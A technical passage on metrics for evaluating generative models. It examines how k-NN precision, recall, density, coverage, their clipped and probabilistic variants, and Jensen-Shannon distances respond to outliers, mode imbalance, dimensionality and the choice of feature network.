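Both rules also set the weight given to diversity without regard to what the model is for. Someone who needs a few convincing pictures can accept low recall, but someone who needs training data for a medical classifier may not be able to. Sajjadi and colleagues rejected equal weights for the precision-recall curve for a similar reason. With the harmonic mean, the weight also changes with the scores. For model A above, a small error in recall moves the harmonic mean about seven times as much as the same error in precision, so most of the bias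 and noise in recall carries over into the merged score.

Letting the user choose the weights solves only part of the problem. Suppose a third model, C, has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.95. With a weight w on precision and 1 − w on recall, A scores 0.35 + 0.6w, C scores 0.95 − 0.6w and B scores 0.60. Neither A nor C beats B on both measures, but at least one of them always scores 0.65 or more, so no weighted sum selects B, the balanced model that the harmonic mean selects.

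Ranking the candidates on each measure avoids the mismatch in scale between density and coverage. *BayesNDE* (2026), a method for estimating probability densities, chooses among snapshots this way, using several other measures. For each measure, it calculates the share of competing snapshots that do better, and then it averages these shares. The measures don't have to be on a common scale, but the result depends on which candidates are in the comparison. Suppose a third model is compared with A and B. If it has a precision and recall of 0.50, B wins. If it has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.20 instead, A wins, even though the scores of A and B are unchanged.

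It is often simpler to set a minimum for one measure and then choose the model with the highest value on the other. Among A, B and C, a minimum recall of 0.5 selects B, and a minimum precision of 0.9 selects A. The minimum still depends on a judgement about what the model is for, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

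## How much one stray sample changes each score

Merging two scores or setting a minimum for one of them works only if the scores themselves can be trusted, and a single odd sample can move some of them a long way. In the five-point example, the real samples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the generated ones lie at 1.5, 2.5, 6 and 7, and k is 1. Deleting the real sample at 10 changes the scores as follows:

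| Score | With the sample at 10 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Density | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Coverage and recall change only because they are now averaged over four real samples instead of five. In a set of 10,000, the same deletion would change them by at most 0.0001. Adding real samples between 0 and 3 would not reduce the effect on precision, because even with thousands more of them, the ball around 10 would still make the samples at 6 and 7 count as realistic. Density depends on the same ball, but with k = 5 its drop would be only about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

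Recall is just as sensitive to outliers in the generated set. If the model also produces a sample at 20, its nearest generated neighbour is 13 away, so its ball runs from 7 to 33 and includes the real sample at 10. Recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because of a sample that resembles nothing in the data. Coverage stays at 0.8, since no ball around a real sample reaches 20.

Researchers disagree about what an outlier is. If precision and recall measure support, one real sample at 10 shows that the data reach that far, however rarely, and a model that generates 10 has made no mistake. Naeem and colleagues instead regard an outlier as a corrupted file or a freak case, and require that one outlier not change a score. Neither view justifies the k-NN ball, which counts everything from 3 to 17 as real because of one sample.

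### One ball in 64 dimensions

Naeem and colleagues tested this with two normal distributions in 64 dimensions. They centred the real one on zero and shifted the generated one by μ in every coordinate, with μ from −1 to 1. Without outliers, all four scores fell as μ moved away from zero. They then added one outlier to either the real or the generated set. They give its position as 1 in every coordinate in the text, but as 3 in the figure caption. Only 3 fits their results, because a point at 1 in every coordinate is √64 = 8 from the centre, about as far as an ordinary sample.

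With 10,000 real samples, an ordinary ball has a radius of about 8.5, while the ball around an outlier at 3 has a radius of about 22. A typical generated sample is 8√((3 − μ)² + 1) from that outlier, which is 25.3 at μ = 0, 21.5 at μ = 0.5 and 17.9 at μ = 1. The generated samples therefore enter the ball at around μ = 0.5, where Naeem and colleagues saw precision start to rise. By μ = 1 nearly all of them are inside, so precision is close to 1 even though the two distributions hardly overlap. An outlier in the generated set similarly raised recall once μ fell below −0.4. Adding an outlier barely changed density or coverage.

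This outlier's ball has more than 10²⁵ times the volume of an ordinary one, because the volume of a ball grows with the radius to the power of the dimension. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the large balls for precision because they assumed that these cover only a small part of the space, which is false in high dimensions. Their argument does hold for a perfect model, whose samples are equally likely to land in the ball around any real sample, whatever its radius. Only a bad model can put most of its output into one outlier's ball, but precision is supposed to detect bad models.

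Naeem and colleagues generated images with StyleGANs trained on celebrity faces and on bedrooms. They ranked the images by distance to their k-th nearest generated neighbour and set aside the most isolated eleventh. These images had more distortions and stranger content than the rest. When the researchers gradually added them back, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. If real variety in the odd images explained some of the rise in recall, coverage should have risen more. The outliers were part of the models' normal output, so recall computed in the usual way already includes this inflation.

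Large balls around generated samples also make recall less stable. *The FID Lottery* explains that each new draw of generated samples moves all the balls, so many real samples switch between covered and uncovered together.

It is less clear whether a larger k helps. Sykes and colleagues found in 2024 that one real outlier distorted their k-NN precision-recall curve at k = 4, especially near its ends. Setting k to the square root of the sample size largely removed the effect. In a similar test, Park and Kim found that precision suffered at every k they tried.

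### When outliers add up

Park and Kim argue that density is still vulnerable to outliers whose balls overlap. One outlier adds 1/k to the score of each generated sample in its ball, but s outliers add s/k to the score of each sample that lies in all s balls.

Even one outlier visibly affects density if the model is bad enough. Park and Kim repeated the shift test over a wider range, from −3 to 3 in every coordinate, with a real outlier near −2. As the generated samples moved towards the outlier, density stopped falling at a shift of about −1 and then barely changed. With k = 5, a generated sample that lies only in the outlier's ball scores exactly 1/5, wherever it is in the ball.

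Park and Kim's test with several outliers used CIFAR-10 and DeepInversion, a method that reconstructs images from the internal statistics of a trained classifier. The resulting images match those statistics but look distorted. Park and Kim picked generated images unusually far from the real ones and added them to the real set. A single outlier raised precision by about 0.9. Density rose more slowly, but with five outliers it had risen more than precision. The test is severe because the outliers came from the model's own output, so other generated images are likely to resemble them.

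Both scores then dropped suddenly once the outliers outnumbered k. If five outliers lie close together and k is 5, each has only four others nearby, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is an ordinary image and its ball is huge. A generated sample inside all five balls gets 5/5 = 1 from the outliers alone. With a sixth outlier, each has five others nearby, so the balls shrink.

Ordinary balls can also overlap too much, which raised density to nearly 1,000 when Park and Kim made the generated distribution too narrow. With k = 5 and 10,000 real samples, that density means the average generated sample lies in nearly 5,000 real balls. In 64 dimensions, the real samples form a shell about 8 from the centre, and a typical one is about 8.5 from its fifth nearest neighbour. A point at the centre is therefore inside most real samples' balls, although no real sample is near it. *GICDM* (2026) warns that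 points that neighbour too many others distort distance-based scores in general.

Real datasets already contain outliers that have this effect. Salvy and colleagues looked into why RESFLOW, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, had a density of 2.47, the highest of 13 generators. About 97% of the 50,000 balls around the real images contained no RESFLOW images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on an almost entirely grey picture of a ship, a cat on an object of its own colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. The reported counts imply that the 152 fullest balls account for at least 45% of the density.

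### Probabilistic precision and recall

An evaluator can also leave unusual samples out of the support. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) proposes α-precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the region of the most typical fraction α of the real data, and a matching β-recall. One outlier affects these scores only if α or β is large. Park and Kim object that the method requires training a special feature space, which takes a lot of computation for a dataset as large as ImageNet.

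Park and Kim keep the usual features but give every real sample the same reach,

R = a × the average distance from a real sample to its k-th nearest real neighbour,

with a = 1.2 and k = 4. They then replace the yes or no of a ball with a probability that decreases with distance. For a real sample x_i and a generated sample y_j,

p_ij = 1 − ‖x_i − y_j‖/R, or 0 if the two are more than R apart.

They interpret p_ij as the chance that y_j belongs to the part of the support around x_i. The sample is outside the support only if it is outside every part. Treating these events as independent gives

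P-precision = (1/M) × the sum, over all y_j, of 1 − (1 − p_1j)(1 − p_2j)…(1 − p_Nj).

P-recall swaps the two sets and takes R from the generated samples. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

In the five-point example with k = 1, the real samples' nearest-neighbor distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. Their mean is 2.2, so R is 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64. The generated samples at 6 and 7 are at least 3 from every real sample and score 0. Those at 1.5 and 2.5 score 0.99 and 0.98, so P-precision is 0.49. Removing the real sample at 10 lowers R to 1.2 and P-precision to 0.41, while precision drops from 1.0 to 0.5. The change in P-precision comes from the outlier's effect on R, which would be negligible among 10,000 samples.

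In Park and Kim's shift test, P-precision was only 0.006 when the generated samples were centred on the same point as the outlier's distribution. They also tested ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, by gradually replacing 5% of the typical real images with the most isolated ones. Precision rose by 0.2 and P-precision by 0.05. Density rose less than precision at first but more by the end. P-precision became more sensitive to outliers when they put back either the individual radii or the yes-or-no rule, so both changes help make it less sensitive.

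However, Salvy and colleagues found that P-precision barely fell when they shifted the generated data slightly. The product in the formula may explain this, because many small probabilities combine into a score near 1. A sample at 90% of the maximum distance R from 50 real samples gets p = 0.1 from each, but its score is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.995. In another test, they replaced equal shares of the real and generated CIFAR-10 images with noise. P-precision and P-recall drifted even though the two sets still matched. R is an average, so one outlier hardly moves it, but a large group of them can.

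There is also no formula for the score a perfect model should get. Salvy and colleagues measured a P-precision of 0.925 on two identical 32-dimensional normal distributions.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues keep the counting of density but limit how much any ball or sample can contribute. Clipped Density takes three steps:

1. Shrink every real ball whose radius is above the median radius to the median.
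2. Count the shrunken balls that contain each generated sample, divide by k, replace any result above 1 with 1, and average over the generated samples.
3. Divide by the score that the real samples get in the same way, leaving out each sample's own ball, and cap the result at 1.

Shrinking the balls limits the influence of outliers. The cap in the second step prevents samples in crowded places from making up for bad ones elsewhere. The division gives a perfect model a score near 1. A bad sample scores 0, so replacing a tenth of a perfect model's output with noise would lower the score by about a tenth.

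In the five-point example, the median radius is 1, so the ball around 10 now runs only from 9 to 11. The generated samples at 6 and 7 score 0 and those at 1.5 and 2.5 score 1, so they average 0.5. The real samples average 0.8 because no other ball contains the real sample at 10. Clipped Density is therefore 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 if we delete the outlier. The outlier now affects the score only as one of the N samples averaged in the divisor.

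Shrinking the balls alone lowered RESFLOW's density from 2.47 to 0.00. DiT-XL-2, a much better generator trained on ImageNet, started at 0.83. Its density fell to 0.43 after shrinking the balls and 0.29 after capping the samples, then rose to 0.74 after dividing by the real data's score. The real images therefore scored only about 0.39 against each other. Shrinking half of all balls affects far more than a few outliers, so generated samples in sparse but legitimate parts of the data also count for less. The division corrects for this on average, but a model that avoids those parts still has an advantage over one that reproduces them faithfully.

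Clipped Coverage, the corrected form of coverage described earlier, caps the count in each real ball at k. It does not change the radius, because the count is meaningful only if each ball contains k other real samples to compare it with. An outlier's ball adds at most 1/N to the raw score, even if it contains thousands of generated samples.

To correct the raw score, Salvy and colleagues find the number m for which a mix of m perfect samples and M − m bad ones has the same expected score, and report m/M. With k = 5 and large samples, the formulas give:

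| Share of noise in a perfect model's output | Coverage | Raw score | Clipped Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Salvy and colleagues repeated the shift test in 32 dimensions with 25,000 samples, adding a real outlier at 3 in every coordinate and a bad generated sample at −3. A robust score should fall equally fast in both directions. The real outlier made precision and density lopsided, and the bad generated sample did the same to recall. Across all of their own tests, Salvy and colleagues found that only Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage behaved as they should. The pass-or-fail suite of Räisä and colleagues also includes a shift test with an outlier.

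Since they also chose the tests, results from another group carry more weight. *CADMA* treated six CIFAR-10 classes as the real data and gradually replaced generated images from those classes with images from the other four. The correct diversity score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.33. The second column gives errors from a similar test on clusters of points:

| Score | Average error, CIFAR-10 | Average error, clusters |
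|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.179 | 0.214 |
| Coverage | 0.189 | 0.203 |
| P-recall | 0.079 | 0.283 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| *CADMA*'s own score | 0.025 | 0.023 |

Coverage barely reacts to one outlier, but it did no better than recall here because it stays high even when half the output is stray. P-recall did well on images but did the worst of these five on the clusters, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the data. *CADMA* also limits large balls, but it cuts them off at the mean radius instead of the median.

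### One sample in a histogram

A Jensen-Shannon distance computed from bins doesn't use balls, so a sample can't affect the score beyond its own bin. Suppose the real and generated histograms match exactly, and we add one outlier to the N real samples, in a bin of its own. Its share of the real data is ε = 1/(N + 1), and the divergence is about ε/2 bits, or 0.00005 bits for N = 10,000. With 100 bins and 10,000 samples in each set, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.0036 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 bits, which is ten times the effect of the outlier.

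If the real and generated histograms differ to begin with, one stray real sample can change the Jensen-Shannon distance between them by at most √0.00005, or about 0.007. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the new real histogram is within that distance of the old one. In the 64-dimensional shift test, by contrast, one sample moved precision from near 0 to near 1.

This holds only if the outlier doesn't change the bins. Suppose all the other values lie between 0 and 10, and the evaluator divides the range from the smallest to the largest value into ten equal bins. One value of 1,000 stretches each bin to a width of about 100. All the other values fall into the first bin, and the distance drops almost to zero however bad the model is. With k-means bins, an outlier may end up alone in a cluster, which leaves K − 1 bins for the other values. An outlier hardly changes quantile bins.

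Because the Jensen-Shannon score is this stable, it also barely changes when a single sample matters. If one real patient in 10,000 has a rare disease, a model that never generates such a patient scores only 0.00005 bits worse, and so does a model that generates one physically impossible patient record in 10,000. Neither difference stands out from the noise. Coverage and recall have the same problem, since missing one real sample lowers them by only 1/N. An evaluator has to examine individual samples to find such cases, as Salvy and colleagues did when they traced RESFLOW's density to a grey ship and a two-legged horse.

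## What each score sees when some modes become rare

The scores also use different definitions of diversity. Recall measures whether every mode of the real data appears somewhere in the model's output. The Jensen-Shannon distance also measures whether each mode appears about as often as it does in the real data, as does coverage when k is small.

### Present at all, or present as often

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues take the first view, arguing that the classic definition of recall is enough to separate the quality of the samples from how much of the data the generator reaches. They use FID alongside it to compare the densities. A practical argument for this view is that wrong proportions are fairly easy to repair after training. If a model makes a mode 10% of the time instead of 50%, a user with a classifier can draw 50,000 samples, keep 5,000 of each mode and discard the rest, but drawing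 more samples can't recover a mode that the model never makes. The proportions in the real data may also be an accident of data collection.

The second view suits anyone who uses generated samples in place of real ones. If half of the real patients have a disease but only a tenth of the generated ones do, any average that depends on the disease will be wrong, even though both groups are present. *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data* (Liu, 2023) raises a related concern that using a GAN to add samples to a skewed dataset can make the skew worse, for instance by race or gender.

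A rare mode can also be a sign that the generator will lose it, because underproduced modes tend to fade further under the usual GAN loss. Eide and colleagues add that a lost mode is hard to recover, since the first samples from it have almost no effect on the update. A score that falls while the mode is still only rare gives the developer time to stop training before the mode is lost.

The two views conflict on one test. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a suite of pass-or-fail checks for fidelity and diversity scores. In one check, the real data have five modes, and the generator produces those five, then adds up to five invented ones. The number of generated samples stays at 1,000, so by the end each real mode gets half as many as it should. Recall passed this check and coverage failed. When Salvy and colleagues ran the suite on Clipped Coverage, it also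 failed, because it fell as invented modes were added. They reply that it should fall, since the real modes are now underrepresented. In some other checks, Räisä and colleagues accept either reading, as long as a score is consistent with one of them.

### Two equal modes in shares of 0.9 and 0.1

In the earlier example of two equally common real modes that a model makes in shares of 0.9 and 0.1, ideal recall is still 1, while coverage and the Jensen-Shannon distance already register the imbalance. The large-sample values for this and other shares are:

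| Shares of the two modes | Ideal recall | Coverage, k = 5 | Divergence, bits | Distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.147 | 0.38 |
| 99/1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.56 |

Between the last two rows, recall halves while the other scores hardly change. That change in the model matters most to someone who needs at least a few samples of every mode. For someone who needs correct frequencies, the model was already almost as bad at 99/1.

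Coverage changes little at 70/30, where the Jensen-Shannon distance is already well above zero. But coverage can be computed without knowing the modes, while the distance in the table assumes bins that separate the two modes, which an evaluator who doesn't know them may not have.

### Dropping modes one at a time or all together

Naeem and colleagues tested this with a mixture of ten Gaussian modes in 64 dimensions. The generated data started identical to the real data and ended with a single mode, in one of two ways. In sequential dropping, the modes disappeared one after another, and recall and coverage both fell. In simultaneous dropping, nine modes shrank together while the tenth grew. Coverage fell gradually, but recall stayed flat until about 90% of the samples were in one mode, then dropped suddenly when the other modes vanished.

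The same contrast appeared on MNIST as the share of zeros grew. Recall did not reflect the loss of diversity until zeros made up more than 90% of the samples. The paper's text calls this test sequential, but its figure plots the share of zeros, and simultaneous dropping should produce a flat recall like this one.

Recall stays high for so long because the k-NN balls grow as samples become sparser. With 10,000 generated samples and 90% of them in one mode, each of the other nine modes still has about 111, and their balls are large enough to fill the gaps between samples. Even one sample can be enough for recall to count a mode as covered. Its nearest neighbours all lie in other modes, so its ball extends to those modes and, if the modes are well separated, contains the whole of its own.

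Räisä and colleagues repeated both tests in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, with 1,000 samples in each set. To pass the simultaneous test, a diversity score had to be at least 0.1 below its starting value by the time the dropping was 95% complete. Recall failed even this mild requirement, while coverage passed. Both scores passed the sequential test. Recall's result on the simultaneous test is a failure only under the second view of diversity. All ten modes are present until the very end, so under Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' definition recall should stay flat.

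How well coverage performs depends on the standard it is judged against. In *TopP&R*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023) ran the tests with seven modes and moved the samples lost from the other modes to the first. Recall did not respond to simultaneous dropping, and coverage fell more slowly than their reference line. They also shrank nine of ten classes of ImageNet photographs together, and report that both recall and coverage responded poorly.

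The large-sample formula for coverage reproduces this lag. For ten equal modes and k = 5:

| Share of samples in one mode | Overlap with the real data | Ideal recall | Coverage | Divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, falls linearly as the share of samples in one mode grows. Coverage has lost only 0.07 when that share reaches 50%, and most of its fall comes after 70%. So coverage falls throughout, as Naeem and colleagues say, but mostly late, as Kim and colleagues say.

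Sequential dropping doesn't distinguish recall from coverage. If five of the ten modes disappear and the other five share the samples equally, both scores are about 0.50. A study that only removes whole modes therefore can't show which kind of diversity a score measures.

Kim and colleagues' own recall came closest to their line. It estimates a smoothed density for each set and keeps only the regions where that density exceeds a threshold for noise. A mode that becomes rare enough presumably falls below the threshold, so this recall depends on frequency even though Kim and colleagues define it by support.

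### Removing classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10

Liu compared the Jensen-Shannon score with four other measures on real images: FID, the Inception Score, a variant of the Inception Score called the MODE score, and Richardson and Weiss's count of bins that differ significantly. Liu built ten sets of images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the first set contained only class 0, the second contained classes 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten classes. Liu then scaled each score to run from 0 (more diverse) to 1 (less diverse).

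The Jensen-Shannon score, the bin count and FID were about equally good at detecting missing classes. All three got steadily worse as classes disappeared, but on CIFAR-10 they didn't change until at least six classes were gone. The Inception Score worked on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it didn't reflect the missing classes until only one digit was left. The MODE score was inconsistent on both datasets.

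The k-means bins must have mixed the classes, because bins that separated all ten perfectly would not have produced the flat stretch in the divergence. With such bins, the divergence would be 0.05 bits after one class was removed and 0.40 after six, just over half of the 0.76 it would reach with one class left. Mixing is plausible if Liu clustered raw pixels, as Richardson and Weiss did, because photographs of cats and trucks can share a background colour, while digits differ in their strokes. FID uses no bins, so its flat stretch needs another explanation. The scaling may have hidden small early changes.

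Liu also trained DCGAN, a popular early GAN for images, on each dataset and scored 5,000 samples. On CIFAR-10 it made only two classes, and all five measures gave the worst score, 1.0. On MNIST they disagreed completely:

| Measure | Scaled score, DCGAN on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Bins that differ | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.74 |
| MODE score | 0.50 |
| FID | 0.22 |
| Inception Score | 0.02 |

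Liu suspects noise in the generated digits. Nobody had counted the digits by class, so the table can't show which measure was closest. The study concludes that no single measure is reliable across different kinds of image.

Fox and colleagues got a clearer response from coverage on photographs. They started with 100 generated images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed 100 classes at a time until 100 were left. Coverage changed strongly, as a diversity score should, and density stayed nearly constant, as a fidelity score should. However, they used a newer feature network, and their test also removed whole modes.

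### A few samples can reach many balls

Salvy and colleagues make much the same objection to coverage as *CADMA* does, and they credit it to Park and Kim. The objection is that a few generated samples can fall inside the balls around many real samples, and more generated samples in the same place may then not increase coverage.

Suppose there are 10,000 real samples and k is 5. A model draws 2,000 samples from the right distribution, and its other 8,000 are copies of one realistic picture. Each of the 2,000 good samples lies in five balls on average, and together they reach about 60% of the balls around real samples. Coverage is therefore about 0.60, even though 80% of the model's output is the same picture. With 100 equally filled bins, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.57 bits, which gives a distance of 0.76.

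Clipped Coverage, which gives a ball full credit only if it contains at least k generated samples, is about 0.20 for this model. In the ten-mode example, by the same large-sample reasoning, it is about 0.62 when half of the samples are in one mode and 0.20 when 90% are, which almost matches the overlap. The objection is a good reason to prefer Clipped Coverage when frequencies matter, but coverage is still useful because it moves in the right direction.

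The rarer a mode is in the real data, the harder it is for any of the scores to detect its omission. If a model omits a mode that makes up a share π of the data, recall and coverage fall by about π and the divergence rises by about π/2 bits. Salvy and colleagues tested this by adding up to 2,500 photographs of trucks to 20,000 real images of eight other CIFAR-10 classes, with no trucks in the generated set. Clipped Coverage fell as they added more trucks. They report that it responded to a mode that makes up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one image. A share of 0.125%, or 25 trucks, fits their set-up better. At that share, the score should fall by only about 0.001, which would be hard to detect between two separately drawn sets.

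### Less variety inside a mode

A model can generate every mode in the right proportion and still produce nearly the same picture each time within a mode. Fox and colleagues call this mode shrinkage. They produced it by raising the guidance of DiT-XL-2 through five levels, averaging six runs for each of two sets of 15 ImageNet classes. Density rose, as it should, but coverage changed only slightly. Salvy and colleagues found that guidance even raised Clipped Coverage on the same model, because real samples with a few generated neighbours gained more, while those with none stayed at zero.

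The only diversity score that reacted strongly in Fox and colleagues' test was their own, Recall Entropy. It is the entropy of the generated data minus that of the real data, and they estimate both from nearest-neighbour distances. For sets of equal size, it comes to

d × (average log distance among generated samples − average log distance among real samples),

where d is the number of dimensions and each distance runs from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. If the generated samples move to half their proper distance from one another, the score falls by d log 2. It doesn't check whether the samples are realistic, so widely scattered noise scores high. Fox and colleagues therefore read it together with a fidelity score.

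They didn't test k-NN recall, which can do better than coverage here. In Park and Kim's 64-dimensional example, the generated data have a fifth of the real variance, but coverage stayed at 1. With 10,000 samples, the balls around real samples have a radius of about 8.5, and the nearest generated sample is only about 7 away, so nearly every real ball contains one. The generated samples sit closer together, so their balls have a radius of about 3.8 and reach almost no real samples, which puts recall close to 0. Recall also passed Räisä and colleagues' check with a narrower or wider Gaussian, while coverage failed it. So coverage is the better guide when modes become rare, but recall can be better when each mode shrinks towards its centre.

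The Jensen-Shannon distance depends on the bins. Suppose a mode is a normal distribution in one dimension and the model gives it half the proper standard deviation. With two bins that meet at the centre, each bin holds half of the real data and half of the generated data, so the distance is 0. Four bins at the quartiles of the real data give a divergence of 0.086 bits, or a distance of 0.29. Bins that match whole classes, such as the ten digits, can't detect this narrowing within a class.

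## Sample size, dimension and the choice of features

The k-NN scores also depend on the evaluator's choices, just as the Jensen-Shannon distance depends on the choice of bins. Two distributions that never overlap can get a precision of 0 in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions their precision can be close to 1. Switching to another feature network can change coverage by a factor of 30.

### One sphere inside another

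Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, spread the real data evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. They placed a hypothetical model's samples on the surface of a second sphere with the same centre and varied that sphere's radius. The surfaces coincide only when the second radius is also 1, so precision and recall should peak there and drop to 0 on either side. They do in two dimensions, but in high dimensions precision stays close to 1 when the generated sphere is smaller and falls to 0 when it is slightly larger, while recall does the opposite. Cubes and normal distributions produced the same asymmetry.

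This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, two points on the real sphere are about √2 apart, while a generated sample at radius s is about √(1 + s²) from a real one. If s is below 1, the generated samples are closer to the real samples than the real samples are to each other, so they land inside the real balls, whereas they land outside if s is above 1. Nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than typical pairs, but that changes the outcome only when s is near 1.

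With 10,000 samples from each sphere, 64 dimensions and k = 5, a real ball has a radius of about 1.10 and so contains the centre of the sphere. The geometry then gives roughly these scores:

| Score | Generated radius 0.8 | Generated radius 1 | Generated radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Density | 28 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

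Density and coverage agree with precision because all three use balls around real samples. On density and coverage alone, the smaller sphere would score higher than a perfect model, even though none of its samples lies on the real sphere. Park and Kim's narrow normal distribution is another example.

Collecting more data hardly helps. Ten times as many samples would shrink the radius of the ball around a real sample from 1.10 to 1.04, and halving the radius would take more than 10¹⁵ times as many. In Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's experiments, larger samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made no visible difference above 64.

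They also offer a proof that precision tends to 1 inside the sphere and 0 outside as the dimension grows, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. The proof for the inside has a gap, because it assumes that some real sample has no other real sample within √2. This is extremely unlikely, since half of the sphere lies within that distance of any point on it. The argument from right angles still gives the same limit for any sphere smaller by a fixed factor, and the simulations are consistent with it.

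Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found the same asymmetry in real images when they moved VGG-16 features of celebrity faces and CIFAR-10 photographs towards or away from their mean. They then changed the contrast of the images themselves. Washed-out images at 0.4 times the normal contrast got higher precision than unaltered ones, so a developer relying on precision would conclude that fading the colours improves fidelity. Badly over-exposed images at twice the normal contrast got higher recall than the washed-out ones.

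### Taking the lower of two scores

The direction of the error depends on which set the balls surround. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed therefore pair each score with a complement that uses the other set's balls. The complement of precision is the share of generated samples whose own ball contains a real sample. The complement of recall is coverage. Their symmetric precision and symmetric recall are the lower of the two scores in each pair:

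symmetric precision = min(precision, complement of precision),

symmetric recall = min(recall, coverage).

In the example above, both are about 0.01 at radius 0.8, 0.97 at radius 1 and 0.05 at radius 1.2. In the contrast test, both stayed below 0.5 for the washed-out and the over-exposed pictures. Some asymmetry remained, perhaps because VGG-16 responds unequally to more and less contrast.

Taking the minimum works only if at least one score in the pair is correct. *GICDM* constructs a case where both are wrong, with real data on two spheres of different sizes and generated data on two spheres with the radii and proportions swapped. The sets never touch, but in high dimensions the symmetric scores rise above 0, and so do all the other scores.

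Symmetric precision can also be too strict. In one dimension, a normal distribution narrower than the real one generates only realistic values, but its samples are so crowded that many of their balls contain no real sample, and symmetric precision falls. The complement is coverage with the real and generated sets swapped, so it penalises a model for generating some values too often as well as for generating unrealistic ones.

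### Hubs and antihubs

A perfect model has a precision of 0.99 on the sphere, but Naeem and colleagues measured 0.68 on the 64-dimensional normal distribution. The difference comes from hubs, which are among the k nearest neighbours of very many other points, and antihubs, which are among the k nearest neighbours of none.

In a normal distribution, some samples lie slightly closer to the centre than others. The squared distance between two samples is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, so the more central samples are closer to all the others and become hubs, while those far from the centre become antihubs. On an evenly covered sphere, all samples are equally far from the centre, and *GICDM* found no hubs there even in 32 dimensions. More generally, the paper attributes hubs to changes in density, because a sample's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side.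 If the hubs are deleted, the next most central samples become hubs, and a larger set of samples also has hubs.

A perfect model's expected precision falls below 1 because of antihubs. A new sample from the real distribution lies in a real sample's ball exactly when it would be one of that sample's k nearest neighbours, so it misses every ball if it would be an antihub. The expected precision is therefore 1 minus the share of antihubs, and a precision of 0.68 means that about a third of the samples are antihubs. Hubs and antihubs do not change a perfect model's expected density or coverage.

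*GICDM* reports the share of antihubs at k = 5 for several feature networks. The list includes DINOv2 and DINOv3, newer image networks that learn without class labels. Subtracting each share from 1 gives the precision to expect from a perfect model:

| Feature network | Dimensions | Antihubs, ImageNet | Perfect precision, ImageNet | Antihubs, bedrooms | Perfect precision, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
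| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

For bedrooms, a precision of 0.75 would thus be higher than a perfect model's score in VGG-16 features and well below it in DINOv2 features. Evaluators can compute the share of antihubs from the real data alone, so they could easily publish it next to every precision score.

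### Rescaling distances to remove hubs

*GICDM*, by the team behind Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, proposes correcting the distances before computing any score. The method has three steps:

1. Give every real sample a scaling factor and multiply the distance between two samples by both of their factors. Adjust the factors repeatedly until all real samples have the same average distance to their nearest neighbours. Ten rounds brought every average within 0.17% of the mean.
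2. Give each generated sample a factor that makes its average distance to its real neighbours equal to that same value. This step uses only the real data, so one generated sample can't affect another's score.
3. Reject a generated sample if its factor differs too much from those of its real neighbours, where "too much" means more than for 95% of real samples. Repeat the check with ten times as many neighbours.

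Step 3 is necessary because step 2 would otherwise pull even a bad sample into the data. A single check isn't enough because, at some combinations of dimension and sample size, the empty centre of a distribution is about as far from the real samples as those samples are from their own neighbours.

Before the correction, the top 1% of real samples appeared among other samples' nearest neighbours 8.8 times as often as the average sample. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.7 and left almost no antihubs. The corrected scores stayed at 0 on the two pairs of spheres with swapped radii.

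With the correction, Clipped Density passed 23 of the 30 pass-or-fail checks by Räisä and colleagues, up from 18, and Clipped Coverage passed 22, also up from 18. *GICDM* rewrote the criterion for one of the improved checks. The original criterion requires a high fidelity score when the generated normal distribution is too narrow. The new one requires a low score in 64 dimensions, where such samples fall in the empty middle of the real data. The change is reasonable, but it favours the correction.

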